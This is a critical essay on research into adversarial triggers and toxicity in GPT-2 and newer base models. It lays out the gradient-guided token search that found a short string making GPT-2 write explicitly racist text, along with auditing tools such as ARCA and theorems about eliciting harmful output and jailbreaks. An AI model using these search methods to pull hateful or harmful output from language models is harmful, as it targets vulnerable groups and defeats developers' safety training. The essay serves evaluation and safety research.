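Perspective API's known biases affect its scores for model output as well as for human writing. Gehman and colleagues estimated how likely each text was to be in African American English and found a small positive correlation with its toxicity score, including for GPT-2's unprompted samples (r = 0.15). Some of the apparent toxicity may therefore be harmless text in that dialect that was scored too high. The detector can also score abusive text too low when it contains no swearwords or slurs.

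The researchers also judged 100 of GPT-2's outputs themselves and agreed with the detector on 80% of them, compared with 88% for human-written documents. This agreement is high enough to trust large differences, such as the one between 0.4% and 10% in the table, but small rates are very sensitive to errors. If the detector wrongly flagged only 1 in 100 harmless samples, about 60% of the flagged samples behind the 1.6% figure would be false alarms.

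The detector has also changed since 2020. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the same prompts in February 2023. The number scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%. Some of the earlier scores were plainly wrong. A sentence about an Indonesian football club, whose name includes a word that is sexual in English, went from 0.87 to 0.01, and the beginning of a definition of arthropods went from 0.84 to 0.11. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the models' 2020 outputs and found lower toxicity.

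A later version of the detector would thus probably give GPT-2 lower rates. Part of the difference between the 2020 figures and a newer model's score may come from the detector, so a lower score alone doesn't show that models have improved. In one public ranking of 37 models, rescoring old outputs moved an OpenAI model from 35th place to 23rd.

This problem will be harder to fix after December 31, 2026. Perspective API will then stop working, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so researchers won't be able to use it to score old and new text together. They still use the prompts, and *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), a paper on reducing toxicity, tests models on about 1,199 of the challenging ones. *TriEval* (2026) scores text with a language model instead of Perspective API, because changes to the API make results hard to reproduce. This only helps if researchers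 keep using the same model and version, since changing either could shift the scores in the same way.

### Newer corpora and base models

Developers now filter web text much more than OpenAI did in 2019, but a good deal of harmful material remains. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify 3 million web pages. The model labelled 4.1% of pages as toxic in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, compared with 2.1% in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb, two filtered training datasets. Filtering seems to have changed the kind of harm in FineWeb more than the amount. Toxic sexual content was less common there than in Common Crawl (0.9% against 2.2%), but content encouraging self-harm or extreme dieting was more common (1.6% against 0.9%).

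These figures are close to the 4.3% for GPT-2's corpus only by coincidence, because the definitions of toxicity differ. Mendu and colleagues count misinformation and guides to illegal activity as toxic, as well as hatred and sexual content. One of their examples of toxic text is a statement that microwave manufacturers don't want to examine the health effects of their products. Perspective API would be unlikely to rate that statement as toxic.

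Mendu and colleagues also tested six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families, which are much newer than GPT-2. They took 10,376 snippets from web pages, cut each at the point that seemed most likely to lead to toxic text, and let the models continue for 200 tokens. Overall, 26.7% of the results were toxic. The rate was 76% for openings that were already toxic, but this figure is hard to interpret because the judge labelled the opening and continuation together, so a result might have been labelled toxic even if the continuation was harmless.

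The results for openings that were not themselves toxic are more informative. The models continued these with toxic text 12.3% of the time. The rate was about half as high on Gehman and colleagues' prompts, so perhaps 6%. That is above the lower bound of 2.6% for GPT-2, but these samples were ten times as long, the judge used a broader definition, and the models always chose the most likely next token instead of drawing at random. We therefore can't tell from the two figures whether newer base models are more or less toxic than GPT-2. But filtering is unlikely to have solved the problem, given these figures and the score of 31 for Li and colleagues' model, which was trained only on filtered text.

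The more important change may be in what developers want from a base model, since they now usually train it further before release. Li and colleagues argue that some toxic text in the corpus can then be useful. Their model with 10% 4chan text scored higher on the toxicity test than the model without any, but after preference training it scored 13 and the other scored 30. They suggest that a model trained on more examples of toxicity represents the concept more distinctly, which makes toxicity easier to suppress. The result comes from a single small design, but it means that a toxic base model isn't necessarily evidence of careless development. Some recent base models also decline certain requests, which further complicates comparisons with GPT-2.

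The overall rate of toxic text, even if measured perfectly, is too broad a baseline for the triggers that Wallace and colleagues found. Their target was racist text, whereas most toxicity measures also count swearing and other insults. In Mendu and colleagues' test, after openings that the judge considered entirely safe, 9.6% of completions were harmful in some way, but only about 1% promoted hatred or violence. GPT-2's baseline rate for racist text was probably well below its 1.6% for toxic text in general, so a trigger that reliably produces racist text could raise the rate of such text a lot, even if GPT-2 often swears unprompted.

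## Trigger searches on GPT-2 and what they measured

Wallace and colleagues reported a single trigger for GPT-2, made up of six mostly nonsensical tokens, the last of which is a word for Black people. After this trigger, 63 of 100 samples were explicitly racist. GPT-2's unprompted rate for toxic text of any kind is 1.6%, but the sample lengths, sampling settings and judges differed, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure the trigger's effect. Much of the experiment's value as evidence depends on the one comparison made within it.

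### How the search works

The search starts from examples of the text that the attacker wants. Wallace and colleagues first used racist tweets as targets, with non-racist tweets standing in for whatever a user might type. The program looked for a trigger that, placed before the user's text, made the racist tweets likely to follow. For a target y and a user's text t, they give the loss as

log(1 − p(y₁ | t_adv, t)) + log(1 − p(y₂ | t_adv, t, y₁)) + …

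with one term for each token of the target. The program minimises the average of this over many targets and many user texts. Each term falls as the model gives the target token more probability, so a lower loss means that the racist text has become more likely.

The printed loss differs slightly from the usual measure of likelihood, which uses −log p for each token. Raising a token's probability from 0.90 to 0.99 improves the printed loss by 2.3, but raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 improves it by only 0.009. With −log p, the first change improves the loss by only about 0.1 and the second by 2.3. The printed formula may be a slip, since Wallace and colleagues describe their aim as maximising the likelihood of the targets. Both versions push the model towards the target text.

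They then simplified the search by replacing the tweets with thirty racist statements they wrote themselves and leaving out the user's text. They reported similar results. (A later study that repeated the method reports 32 statements.) The simplified search looks for a string that makes these statements likely when they come directly after it. It no longer requires the trigger to work with other text nearby, so whether the trigger is "universal" must be tested afterwards.

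The program finds the string as follows:

1. It starts with six copies of the token "a".
2. It places this string before the target statements and calculates the loss.
3. For the first position in the string, it estimates how much the loss would change if each token in the model's vocabulary replaced the current one, and picks the 100 most promising replacements.
4. It tries those 100 in the model and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss.
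5. It does the same for the other positions, and goes through the string again until the loss stops improving.

The estimate in step 3 makes the search affordable. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10²⁸ strings of six, and even testing every token in one position would mean running the model 50,000 times. But the model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a single calculation gives the gradient, which is how quickly the loss would change if each of those numbers moved slightly. The estimated effect of a swap is then

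(new embedding − old embedding) · gradient

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, the current token's embedding was (1, 0) and the gradient was (0.5, −2). Changing to a token at (0, 1) would give an estimate of −0.5 − 2 = −2.5, a large improvement. Changing to a token at (2, 0) would give +0.5, which is worse than no change. These estimates are only reliable for small movements, and swapping one token for another is a big jump, which is why the program checks the best candidates in the model.

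The general method also includes a beam search, which keeps several versions of the trigger at once in case the best one so far doesn't lead to the best final trigger. Wallace and colleagues kept five versions when they attacked question-answering models, which helped substantially. For GPT-2 they kept only one, so the program took the best swap it found at each position. They had limited computing power and expected a larger search to do better.

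The program measures only how likely the thirty statements are. It doesn't test whether text is racist, and nothing in the procedure refers to a refusal, a filter or any other safety mechanism. If someone replaced the statements with thirty sentences from cookery books, the same program would search for a string that made recipes likely. A successful search therefore shows that a short input can push GPT-2 strongly towards a chosen kind of text, but not that GPT-2 had any protection for the input to defeat.

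### What GPT-2 wrote after the trigger

To test the trigger, Wallace and colleagues gave it to the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, and drew 100 samples, choosing each token from the ten most likely. They read each sample and assigned it one of four labels. They then repeated the test on the 345-million-parameter version, which they had not used in the search.

| Label | 117M model | 345M model |
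|---|---|---|
| Explicitly racist | 63 | 58 |
| About race, but not explicitly racist | 20 | 18 |
| Offensive, but not racist | 25 | 21 |
| None of these | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 110 | 100 |

The first column adds up to 110, but there were only 100 samples. The mistake is probably in one of the middle rows, because the main text also gives the figure of 63 and reports that 98% of samples were racial or offensive, which matches the 2.

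The 98% is less informative than it looks because it includes any text about race, and a trigger that ends by naming a racial group will naturally lead to such text. One sample counted in the 98% is a rambling passage about white privilege and social justice. The 63% is a better measure, but it depends on the judgement of the researchers, who call such labels "highly subjective" and don't mention a second, independent set of labels. One sample they labelled racist is a garbled imitation of a news report about Donald Trump and Black voters, and another reader might have put it in the second row.

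The trigger also worked on the 345M model, so the search found more than a quirk in one model's weights. The larger model's output was also more fluent. But OpenAI trained both models on the same corpus, so the trigger could work on both either because they share a flaw or because both learned accurately from the same racist pages.

### The one-word control

Wallace and colleagues tested whether ending a prompt with a word for Black people is enough to make GPT-2 write racist text. When they gave the model that word alone, only 2 of 100 samples were explicitly racist.

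With 100 samples per prompt, chance can move these rates by several points. A common approximate 95% interval, called the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of samples and z is 1.96. For 63 out of 100 this gives about 53% to 72%, and for 2 out of 100 it gives about 0.6% to 7%. (The simpler textbook formula gives a negative lower limit for the second rate, which is impossible.) The lift over the single word is 61 points, with an interval of roughly 50 to 70, so chance can't explain it. The 345M model's 58% has an interval of about 48% to 67%, which overlaps heavily with the smaller model's, so the experiment can't tell us which of the two is more susceptible.

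This control is the paper's best evidence that the trigger has an effect beyond naming the subject. Both prompts end with the same word, so the subject alone can't explain the large difference between their rates. That difference must come from the five tokens that the search placed in front. Wallace and colleagues also found that they could replace the last word with the name of another ethnic or religious group and still get egregious output, although they don't give a rate.

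But the control can't tell us what those five tokens contribute. They include recognisable English words, some of them in capitals, and might resemble the opening of an angry post. Several other comparisons would help:

- **No prompt.** This would give the baseline rate of explicitly racist text with the same sampling settings, length and labels.
- **Random strings.** Five random tokens in front of the same last word would show whether any odd opening has this effect. If random strings also led to racist text half of the time, the search would have contributed little.
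- **Ordinary hostile sentences.** A person could write a short racist opening in a few seconds. If GPT-2 continued it with racist text in 80% of samples, the trigger would be weaker than plain English, and its main advantage would be that a filter or a reader might not recognise it.
- **A user's text.** All 100 samples followed the trigger alone. Wallace and colleagues show a couple of samples in which harmless words from a user come after the trigger, but they don't report how often this works.

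The lack of a test with a user's text matters for the third-party attack because, in Dana's email program, what she has typed comes between the attacker's message and the suggestion. A rate measured without such text could be much too high for her case.

The same paper has better controls for its question-answering attacks. In those attacks, the trigger contains the attacker's chosen false answer, surrounded by words the search selected. For questions about when something happened, the full trigger made one model give the false answer 44.0% of the time. The false answer alone succeeded 28.6% of the time, so the search added only about 15 percentage points. For "why" questions, the corresponding rates were 31.6% and 0.6%, so nearly all of the effect came from the added words.

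Wallace and colleagues also built question-answering triggers by picking words at random from those that most often appear near the right kind of answer. The best of twenty such triggers did only slightly better than the false answer alone. A similar test on GPT-2 would use strings of words common on racist pages, and would indicate whether the search had found an unusual combination or just some suggestive vocabulary. Wallace and colleagues also shuffled the question-answering triggers, but not the GPT-2 ones.

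### Why the classifier results are easier to interpret

The paper's most dramatic results come from models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where the second sentence does follow, three models were right 89.94% of the time on average. Adding a single word to the start of the second sentence reduced this to 0.55%, which matches the average for the word "championship". Adding "nobody" reduced it further, to about 0.2%.

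Suppose the first sentence is "A woman is playing the violin on a stage" and the second, which clearly follows from it, is "A woman is playing an instrument." Putting "championship" in front of the second sentence makes it ungrammatical, but most readers would still accept that it follows. With that change, however, one of the models answered "neutral" for 98.40% of the pairs, meaning that the second sentence might or might not be true. "Nobody" is a more debatable example because it arguably changes the meaning of a sentence.

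As with the film reviews, people had labelled the pairs in advance, and the researchers had also tested each model on the same pairs without the trigger. The fall in accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% therefore measures an increase in errors. The 63% for GPT-2 is only the share of samples that people found racist, and there were no labelled answers to compare those samples with.

In the film review experiments, Wallace and colleagues banned words that express an opinion, because a trigger such as "amazing" could make a negative review look positive for an obvious reason. Even with this ban, three unrelated words reduced a model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Wallace and colleagues describe no similar ban for GPT-2, and that search produced a trigger that names a racial group. A stricter test would exclude such names and other words strongly associated with racist writing.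 If a trigger still worked, it would be much harder to argue that GPT-2 was just responding to what the words suggest.

### One trigger may not be typical

Heidenreich and Williams (2021), in *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star*, repeated the search on GPT-2 with different targets, covering four topics: the shape of the Earth, the safety of vaccines, human-caused climate change, and PizzaGate, a debunked conspiracy theory. For each topic, they wrote one set of statements supporting a claim, one opposing it, and one mixed. They found 50 triggers for each set, drew 20 samples from each trigger, and judged whether the text was on topic.

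| Topic | Average on-topic rate, by target set | Best trigger's on-topic rate, by target set |
|---|---|---|
| Flat Earth | 6–19% | 55–75% |
| PizzaGate | 17–50% | 50–95% |
| Climate change | 73–86% | 100% |
| Vaccine safety | 83–88% | 100% |

The best trigger can score much higher than the average one. When the targets were statements against a flat Earth, for example, the average trigger produced text on the topic in 6% of samples and the best in 55%. Some of that gap is luck, because the highest of 50 scores, each based on 20 samples, will tend to overstate that trigger's true rate. A reader who saw only the best trigger's score would greatly overestimate how well the search usually works.

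The 63% figure is reasonable evidence about the racist trigger, but not about the share of searches that would succeed. Wallace and colleagues found that searches from different starting points ended with a similar loss, but they give sample results for only one GPT-2 trigger. A similar loss doesn't guarantee similar output, since the program measures the likelihood of the thirty statements and not what GPT-2 writes when it samples freely. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) tested two other triggers and found that they did not consistently produce adversarial text.

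The search controlled the topic of the generated text better than the opinion it expressed. Heidenreich and Williams found that climate triggers tended to produce text accepting human-caused climate change, even when the target statements denied it. Vaccine triggers tended to produce text against vaccines, even when the targets said that vaccines were safe. GPT-2 apparently already leaned toward these positions, and the search could weaken those leanings but not usually reverse them. The racist trigger seems to have done more than introduce a subject on which GPT-2 already had a leaning, because the one-word control, which only named the subject, gave only 2%. The trigger's other tokens must at least have made hostile writing more likely.

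### The same kind of search as an audit

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, present a similar search as a way to find a model's failures before anyone deploys it. They tested it on a 762M version of GPT-2 and on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion adjustable numbers. Their program, ARCA, looks for a prompt x and an output o that

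maximise φ(x, o), provided that f(x) = o

where f(x) is what the model writes if it always picks the most likely next token, and φ is a score that the auditor designs. For example, φ could reward a harmless prompt with a toxic output, or a French prompt with an English output.

The condition f(x) = o is hard to use in a gradient search because it is either true or false. ARCA therefore maximises φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x), where λ weights the output's log-probability. If the whole output has a probability above 0.5, each of its tokens must too, which makes each the most likely token at its position, so the condition holds. In practice it often holds at much lower probabilities.

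Like the earlier search, ARCA changes one token at a time, uses gradients to rank the possible replacements and then evaluates the top-ranked ones exactly. But the earlier search calculates the gradient at the current token, while ARCA averages the gradients at 32 randomly chosen tokens, which should give a better estimate for replacements far from the current token. ARCA can also change the output during the search, so an auditor can look for any toxic output instead of a particular one.

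In the main toxicity test, Jones and colleagues fixed the outputs in advance, using online comments of one to three tokens that at least half of the annotators considered toxic. For each comment, they searched for prompts of two to eight tokens that would make the model write it but contained none of its words. They compared ARCA with AutoPrompt, which builds on the method of Wallace and colleagues, and with GBDA, an attack that adjusts a table of token probabilities and selects actual tokens only at the end.

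For three-token comments on GPT-2, the average success rates were 58% for ARCA, 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA. In calculating these rates, Jones and colleagues excluded comments that no method elicited in any run, because some comments may be impossible to elicit with any prompt. When they included all the three-token comments, every method succeeded less than half the time.

This explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. Carlini and colleagues write that the attack had "under 40%" success in getting GPT-2 to produce toxic text, even with control of every token before it. That can't refer to the 58%, but it could be the rate over all three-token comments. The two figures are consistent if fewer than about 69% of the comments were elicited by at least one run, since 0.58 × 0.69 ≈ 0.40. However, Jones and colleagues show the overall rates only in a graph, and state in the text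 only that success was below half. Carlini and colleagues also don't mention the length of the comments, although longer ones were harder to elicit. Their figure is best read as an estimate for the hardest version of the task.

Neither figure is comparable with the 63% for the racist trigger, which is the share of random samples that were racist after one fixed string. ARCA's figure is the share of chosen comments for which the program found some prompt, usually a different one each time. It mainly measures how good the search is. ARCA scored 58% and AutoPrompt 29% on the same GPT-2 model, so the difference does not reflect how toxic GPT-2 is.

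### What changes when the purpose is auditing

Calling the search an audit is a version of the worst-case reply. An audit needs no attacker, so the objection to the word "attack" does not apply. But Jones and colleagues call what they find "failure modes" and "undesired behaviors", and a similar objection applies to those terms. If a base model should predict what comes next, a toxic output may be a correct prediction.

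Some of the toxic completions that the search found clearly just finish stock phrases. GPT-2 continues "winners and" with "losers", "guinea" with "pig", and "imposed the" with "death penalty". "Losers" is an insult when it is the whole of a comment on a news article, but not in "winners and losers". The search succeeded in these cases because it found the requested output, but an auditor would be wrong to count them as failures of GPT-2.

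Other results are better evidence of a fault. Jones and colleagues also searched for prompts that lead to the names of US senators, and found that GPT-2 continued "Oklahoma Senator" with the name of a senator from Texas. This is a factual error whatever the purpose of the search because, as with the sentence pairs, the right answer doesn't depend on what the developer wants.

An audit can also put conditions on the prompt. In one test, Jones and colleagues required every token of the prompt to look harmless and at least one token of the output to look toxic. ARCA reliably found such pairs, but AutoPrompt never did. The condition is useful because it rules out the least surprising cases, in which an abusive prompt leads to abusive output. But the test scored each token separately, and harmless words can be hostile in combination. One prompt combined a former president's name with words suggesting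 abortion, and GPT-2 completed it with an accusation of murdering children, which is vile but not very surprising after that prompt. A better condition would compare the output with what people usually write after similar prompts.

An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their method, ARCA, can't certify that a model lacks a particular failure. To test how much such searches miss, Carlini and colleagues used brute force to find prompts that made GPT-2 write a very unlikely token. They then gave ARCA the same task, knowing that a solution existed. It succeeded in only 11.1% of cases, and in 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. This task was harder than ARCA's original one because fixed text came between the prompt and the output. Still, if ARCA fails to elicit a toxic comment from GPT-2, the most likely explanation may be that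 the search wasn't good enough.

The name also doesn't limit who can use the program. Jones and colleagues accept that adversaries could use it against deployed systems, but think the chance to fix problems before release outweighs this risk. They also tried 100 of the prompts they had found on GPT-2 on a version of GPT-3, and about a fifth led to toxic text there too. An auditor would take this as a warning that a newer model may share some of an older one's behaviour, but an attacker could also use it to prepare prompts for a model whose weights are secret.

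## Does a nonsense trigger select learned text or cause a malfunction?

After the racist trigger, 63% of GPT-2's samples were explicitly racist, but that rate doesn't explain how six mostly meaningless tokens had this effect. If the objection is right, the trigger picked out a kind of text that GPT-2 had learned from the web; if the malfunction reply is right, it pushed the model into an error. Writing the first explanation as a formula helps show what evidence would support or weaken it.

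### Text from hidden contexts

A web corpus contains many kinds of writing, such as news reports, recipes and arguments on forums. A good prediction of the next word depends on which kind of writing came before it. Call each kind a context. The context is hidden because nothing in the input names it. The chance of toxic output after a trigger is then

P(toxic | trigger) = the sum, over all contexts c, of P(c | trigger) × P(toxic | c)

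The first factor is the probability that a text beginning with the trigger comes from context c, and the second is how often text from that context is toxic. In this model, a trigger can only change the first factor, which follows Bayes' rule:

P(c | trigger) = P(trigger | c) × P(c) / P(trigger)

where P(c) is the context's share of all text.

Suppose there are only two contexts. Hostile text makes up 2% of the total and is toxic 70% of the time, while all other text is toxic 0.2% of the time. With no prompt, the rate of toxic output is 0.02 × 0.7 + 0.98 × 0.002, or about 1.6%. A trigger that is 500 times as likely to occur in hostile text as elsewhere raises the odds of the hostile context from 2:98 to 1,000:98, a probability of 91%. The rate of toxic output then rises to 0.91 × 0.7 + 0.09 × 0.002, or about 64%.

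These numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism, not fitted to GPT-2. They are close to GPT-2's measured rates, but this isn't evidence for the mechanism, because suitable inputs could reproduce almost any pair of rates. The table shows the same example with weaker and stronger triggers.

| How many times likelier the trigger is in hostile text | Probability of the hostile context | Rate of toxic output |
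|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 2% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 50 | 51% | 35% |
| 500 | 91% | 64% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 69% |

A short string can reach a ratio of 500. If six tokens contributed independently, each would only need to be about 2.8 times as likely in hostile text as elsewhere. Only the ratio matters, so the string can be extremely rare in both contexts, and a nonsense trigger doesn't rule out this explanation. The search by Wallace and colleagues should favour strings with a high ratio, since it scores a string by how likely it makes racist statements, with no penalty for being implausible as text.

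GPT-2 could depart from this account in two ways. The trigger might change what GPT-2 writes within a context, so that the output resembles nothing on the web. Or GPT-2 might give the hostile context more weight than the trigger warrants. The second error would be hard to notice, because each racist sentence would still look like something GPT-2 had learned.

### Formal results on eliciting bad behaviour

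Two papers prove theorems about similar models. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, split a model's learned distribution into an ill-behaved part P₋, with weight α, and a well-behaved part P₊, with weight 1 − α. After a prompt s, the weight of the ill-behaved part becomes

1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α) × P₊(s)/P₋(s))

This is Bayes' rule again, and it gives the same 91% as the example when α = 0.02 and the prompt is 500 times as likely under P₋.

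Their main theorem is that if a model has an ill-behaved part, however small its weight, some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as that part. They score each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good, and make three assumptions:

1. The weight α is above zero.
2. The ill-behaved part has an average score of γ or lower, where γ is negative, whatever prompt comes first.
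3. The two parts stay distinguishable, so that each new sentence drawn from P₋ raises the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) by more than β on average.

Then there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, for any small ε, and its length in sentences is

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The length grows slowly as α shrinks because each sentence multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved part by about e^β. Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments on Llama models that β is between 5 and 20 and log 1/α is between 18 and 30. If β is 10, log 1/α is 20 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough even though the ill-behaved part has a weight of about two in a billion.

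This result requires more than a non-zero probability for the behaviour, although people often summarise it as a proof that any such behaviour can be elicited. A language model normally meets that condition, because it gives every string some probability. The other two assumptions are more demanding. A model might not contain a part that stays hostile after every prompt. Its "well-behaved" part might also start to continue in the same style after enough hostile text, and the two parts would then be indistinguishable.

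The theorem also concerns ordinary hostile text rather than nonsense, because its proof constructs the prompt by sampling sentences from P₋. An example is a user giving a base model the opening of a racist pamphlet. Wolf and colleagues point out that shorter prompts may exist, but the theorem doesn't imply that six unrelated tokens will work.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, connect harmful output more directly to the corpus. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as "tutorial on making a cake", and a query that asks for it in some way. They assume a true distribution of answers to each prompt, which the corpus samples from, and a concept is harmful if most of its true answers are. Their first theorem limits how far a model can be from the true distribution on harmful prompts:

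average gap on harmful prompts ≤ (average gap on training prompts + ρ) / h

The gap is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the true distribution give to any set of answers. h is the share of prompts with a harmful concept, and ρ is an allowance for training on a finite sample. For example, if the numerator is 0.01 and h is 5%, the average gap is at most 0.2. So if 90% of true answers to the harmful prompts are harmful, at least 70% of the model's answers must be too. But if h is only 0.5%, the limit is 2, which is useless because the gap cannot exceed 1.

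This supports the objector's view that a base model which has learned its corpus well will reproduce the harmful parts too, but only for prompts from the same distribution as the corpus. Su and colleagues acknowledge other prompts, such as a question about James Bond followed by random characters. They assume the model answers these sensibly because language models generalise well. That assumption may be fair when a person could still understand the question. But using it to show that GPT-2 responds correctly to a nonsense trigger would be circular, because it already assumes that the model responds correctly to unfamiliar input.

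Their second theorem concerns jailbreaks. They assume that preference training leaves harmful answers possible, and that an attacker can shift the model's output distribution by up to some amount by changing the query but not the concept. The attacker then succeeds with a probability of at least

1 − k × (1 − Φ(a))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a is larger when the attacker is stronger or when harmful answers make up a larger share of the possible answers. The number k measures how tightly training has concentrated models in a very safe region. If k is large enough, the bound falls below zero and gives no information. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can shift the output, so it doesn't explain why rewording a request shifts it.

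### What the theorems do to the contrast with refusal-trained models

Both frameworks treat refusal-trained models as base models whose harmful part has become less likely but hasn't disappeared. Wolf and colleagues developed theirs mainly for such models, but say that it also applies to base models, and they tested both kinds. To approximate P₋, they trained a copy of Llama 2 13B on statements that show a particular behaviour, such as hostility to immigration, and used text from the copy as prompts. The base version of Llama 2 13B began giving bad responses after one sentence. The chat version gave only good responses at that point, and turned after a few more. (The trained copy is only a stand-in, because nobody knows how to extract a real "ill-behaved part" from a model.)

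This weakens one version of the objection. If the GPT-2 experiment wasn't an attack because the trigger merely selected text that the model had learned, then many jailbreaks aren't attacks either, since a jailbroken chatbot also draws on text it learned before refusal training. The difference is that the developer of a refusal-trained model deliberately made harmful text less likely, and the jailbreak reverses that, whereas in GPT-2 the likelihood of harmful text comes from the corpus. The objection therefore has to depend on its second premise, about what the developer wanted, and can't rely on the mechanism alone.

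### The extrapolation objection

The hidden-context model describes what a good predictor would do, but nothing guarantees that GPT-2 does this after a nonsense string, because the training loss only covers prefixes in the corpus. Two models could give identical probabilities after every prefix in the corpus, and so have the same training loss, yet respond differently to a string that never occurs there. One might write about football and the other might write abuse. Either response would be an extrapolation, and which model a developer gets depends on the network's design and how it generalises.

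But extrapolation isn't always an error. Almost any new 40-word email is absent from the corpus, and a base model still has to continue it sensibly. Such an email resembles many texts in the corpus, so we know roughly what a good continuation looks like, but for six unrelated tokens we first have to decide which texts they resemble.

Nonsense triggers may resemble junk text. Web pages contain lists of tags, fragments of menus and badly converted documents, and a nonsense string may be much more likely to appear there than in a racist argument. Suppose we add a third context to the earlier example, in which garbled pages make up 1% of text and are toxic 1% of the time. The trigger is still 500 times as likely in hostile text as in ordinary text, but 100,000 times as likely on a garbled page. A good predictor would then give about 99% of the weight to the garbled context, and the rate of toxic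 output would be 1.7%, almost the same as with no trigger.

If GPT-2 wrote toxic text 64% of the time in that situation, it would be failing at its training objective, even though every toxic sentence was a good imitation of hostile web text. So a trigger can both select learned text and cause a malfunction, by making the model produce that text far too often.

### Rearranging the racist trigger

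One way to investigate is to alter the trigger and see what it still produces. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* reports several such tests on the trigger from Wallace and colleagues. The paper doesn't clearly state which model the tests used. It may have been GPT-2 or OPT-350M, a Meta model on which the same trigger also produced racist text.

The trigger's six tokens form four chunks separated by spaces, which can be arranged in 24 orders. Of the six orders that end with the word for Black people, five gave coherent racist output, compared with one of the other 18. If the word's position made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The order of the other three chunks seems to matter much less.

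This result fits the hidden-context model fairly well. The other chunks could act as loose evidence of a hostile context, in almost any order, while the last word gives the language model a subject to continue from. In one order that put this word second to last, the output was a cheerful sentence about a family. The result is harder to explain if the trigger works like a password, where only one exact sequence exploits a flaw. But the paper doesn't report the number of samples per order, and moving the chunks also changed how the software split them into tokens.

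In another test, the researchers deleted chunks of the trigger, starting from the left. Racist output became less frequent with each deletion, and the last word alone didn't have the effect, which agrees with the one-word control. We would expect a gradual decline if each chunk contributed some evidence. However, the researchers took only ten samples for each shortened trigger. If 5 of 10 samples are racist, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 24% to 76%, so samples of this size can't show whether the decline was smooth or sudden.

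The researchers also replaced the trigger's last word. Names of nationalities consistently led to offensive text, although they did not appear in the statements used for the search. Of 100 random English words, only 5 led to problematic output, including "dangerous" and "atheist". The first part of the trigger therefore seems to require a group of people as a target, much as the opening of a racist rant would, rather than making the model abusive about everything. This makes a general breakdown of the model unlikely, but doesn't show whether GPT-2 gives the hostile context the right weight.

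The paper suggests that the trigger works like a point in the same region of the model's internal space as racist text. To test this, the researchers averaged the lists of numbers in GPT-2's final layer over each sentence in ten groups of sentences, then used UMAP to compress the averages into fewer dimensions. The triggers lay close to racist sentences, including ones not used in the search for triggers, and further from positive sentences about the same racial groups. The comparison with positive sentences shows that the closeness isn't only a matter of subject.

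This evidence is weaker than it looks. GPT-2 uses its final layer to predict the next token, so when it is about to write racist text, that layer's activations will probably resemble those it has while reading racist text, whatever the cause. A malfunction that led to racist output could therefore look the same. Triggers for a flat Earth and against vaccination also lay close to sentences that took the opposite view, so closeness doesn't always indicate the same attitude. The researchers warn that compressing the data may give an incomplete picture.

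All of these tests used one racist trigger. We need studies with many more nonsense prompts to find out whether they generally work by selecting learned text.

### Other prompts that look meaningless

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined about 3,500 machine-found prompts for six models, five of them base models with public training data. They had each model continue passages from Wikipedia, then searched for a ten-token string that made it write exactly the same continuation. In their main experiment, on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, they found 208 such strings.

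Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside these strings never occur in Pythia's training corpus. But the pair that joins the string's last token to the continuation's first token is about as common as pairs in natural text. A prompt can therefore look like gibberish to a person even though its ending leads naturally into the output. The racist trigger has the same structure, since it ends with a noun that could begin a sentence.

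Rakotonirina and colleagues then tested what the other tokens contributed:

- **Deletion.** In 73% of the prompts, they could remove at least one token without changing the continuation. These tokens were probably there only because the search had to fill ten places.
- **Replacement.** Some tokens were fillers, which hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace. Others accepted only a few substitutes, usually with a related meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".
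- **Small changes of meaning.** After the researchers replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one nonsense prompt, the continuation changed from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada".

The last example is good evidence that the prompt selects learned text, because the model combined the new word with the rest of the prompt to produce a sensible statement. We would have no reason to expect this if the prompt made the model malfunction. But not all results were this orderly, and most replacements of the remaining tokens changed the continuation a lot.

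Shuffling also had a larger effect than in the study of the racist trigger. Rakotonirina and colleagues measured how much the new continuation overlapped with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.03 when they shuffled all the tokens and only 0.06 when they left the last one in place. The two studies may be compatible, because this test was harder. A shuffled racist trigger succeeds if the model writes anything racist, whereas a shuffled prompt here had to produce nearly the same sentence as the original.

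These changes had much the same effect on natural prompts. On average, the researchers could delete 61% of the tokens in a Wikipedia passage without changing what Pythia wrote next, often leaving a list of words with no grammar. Nonsense prompts may therefore exploit base models' heavy reliance on the last token and a few keywords when processing any text. This makes it less likely that they activate a special fault. But one could also call this reliance a fault, since a better predictor would take the missing grammar into account.

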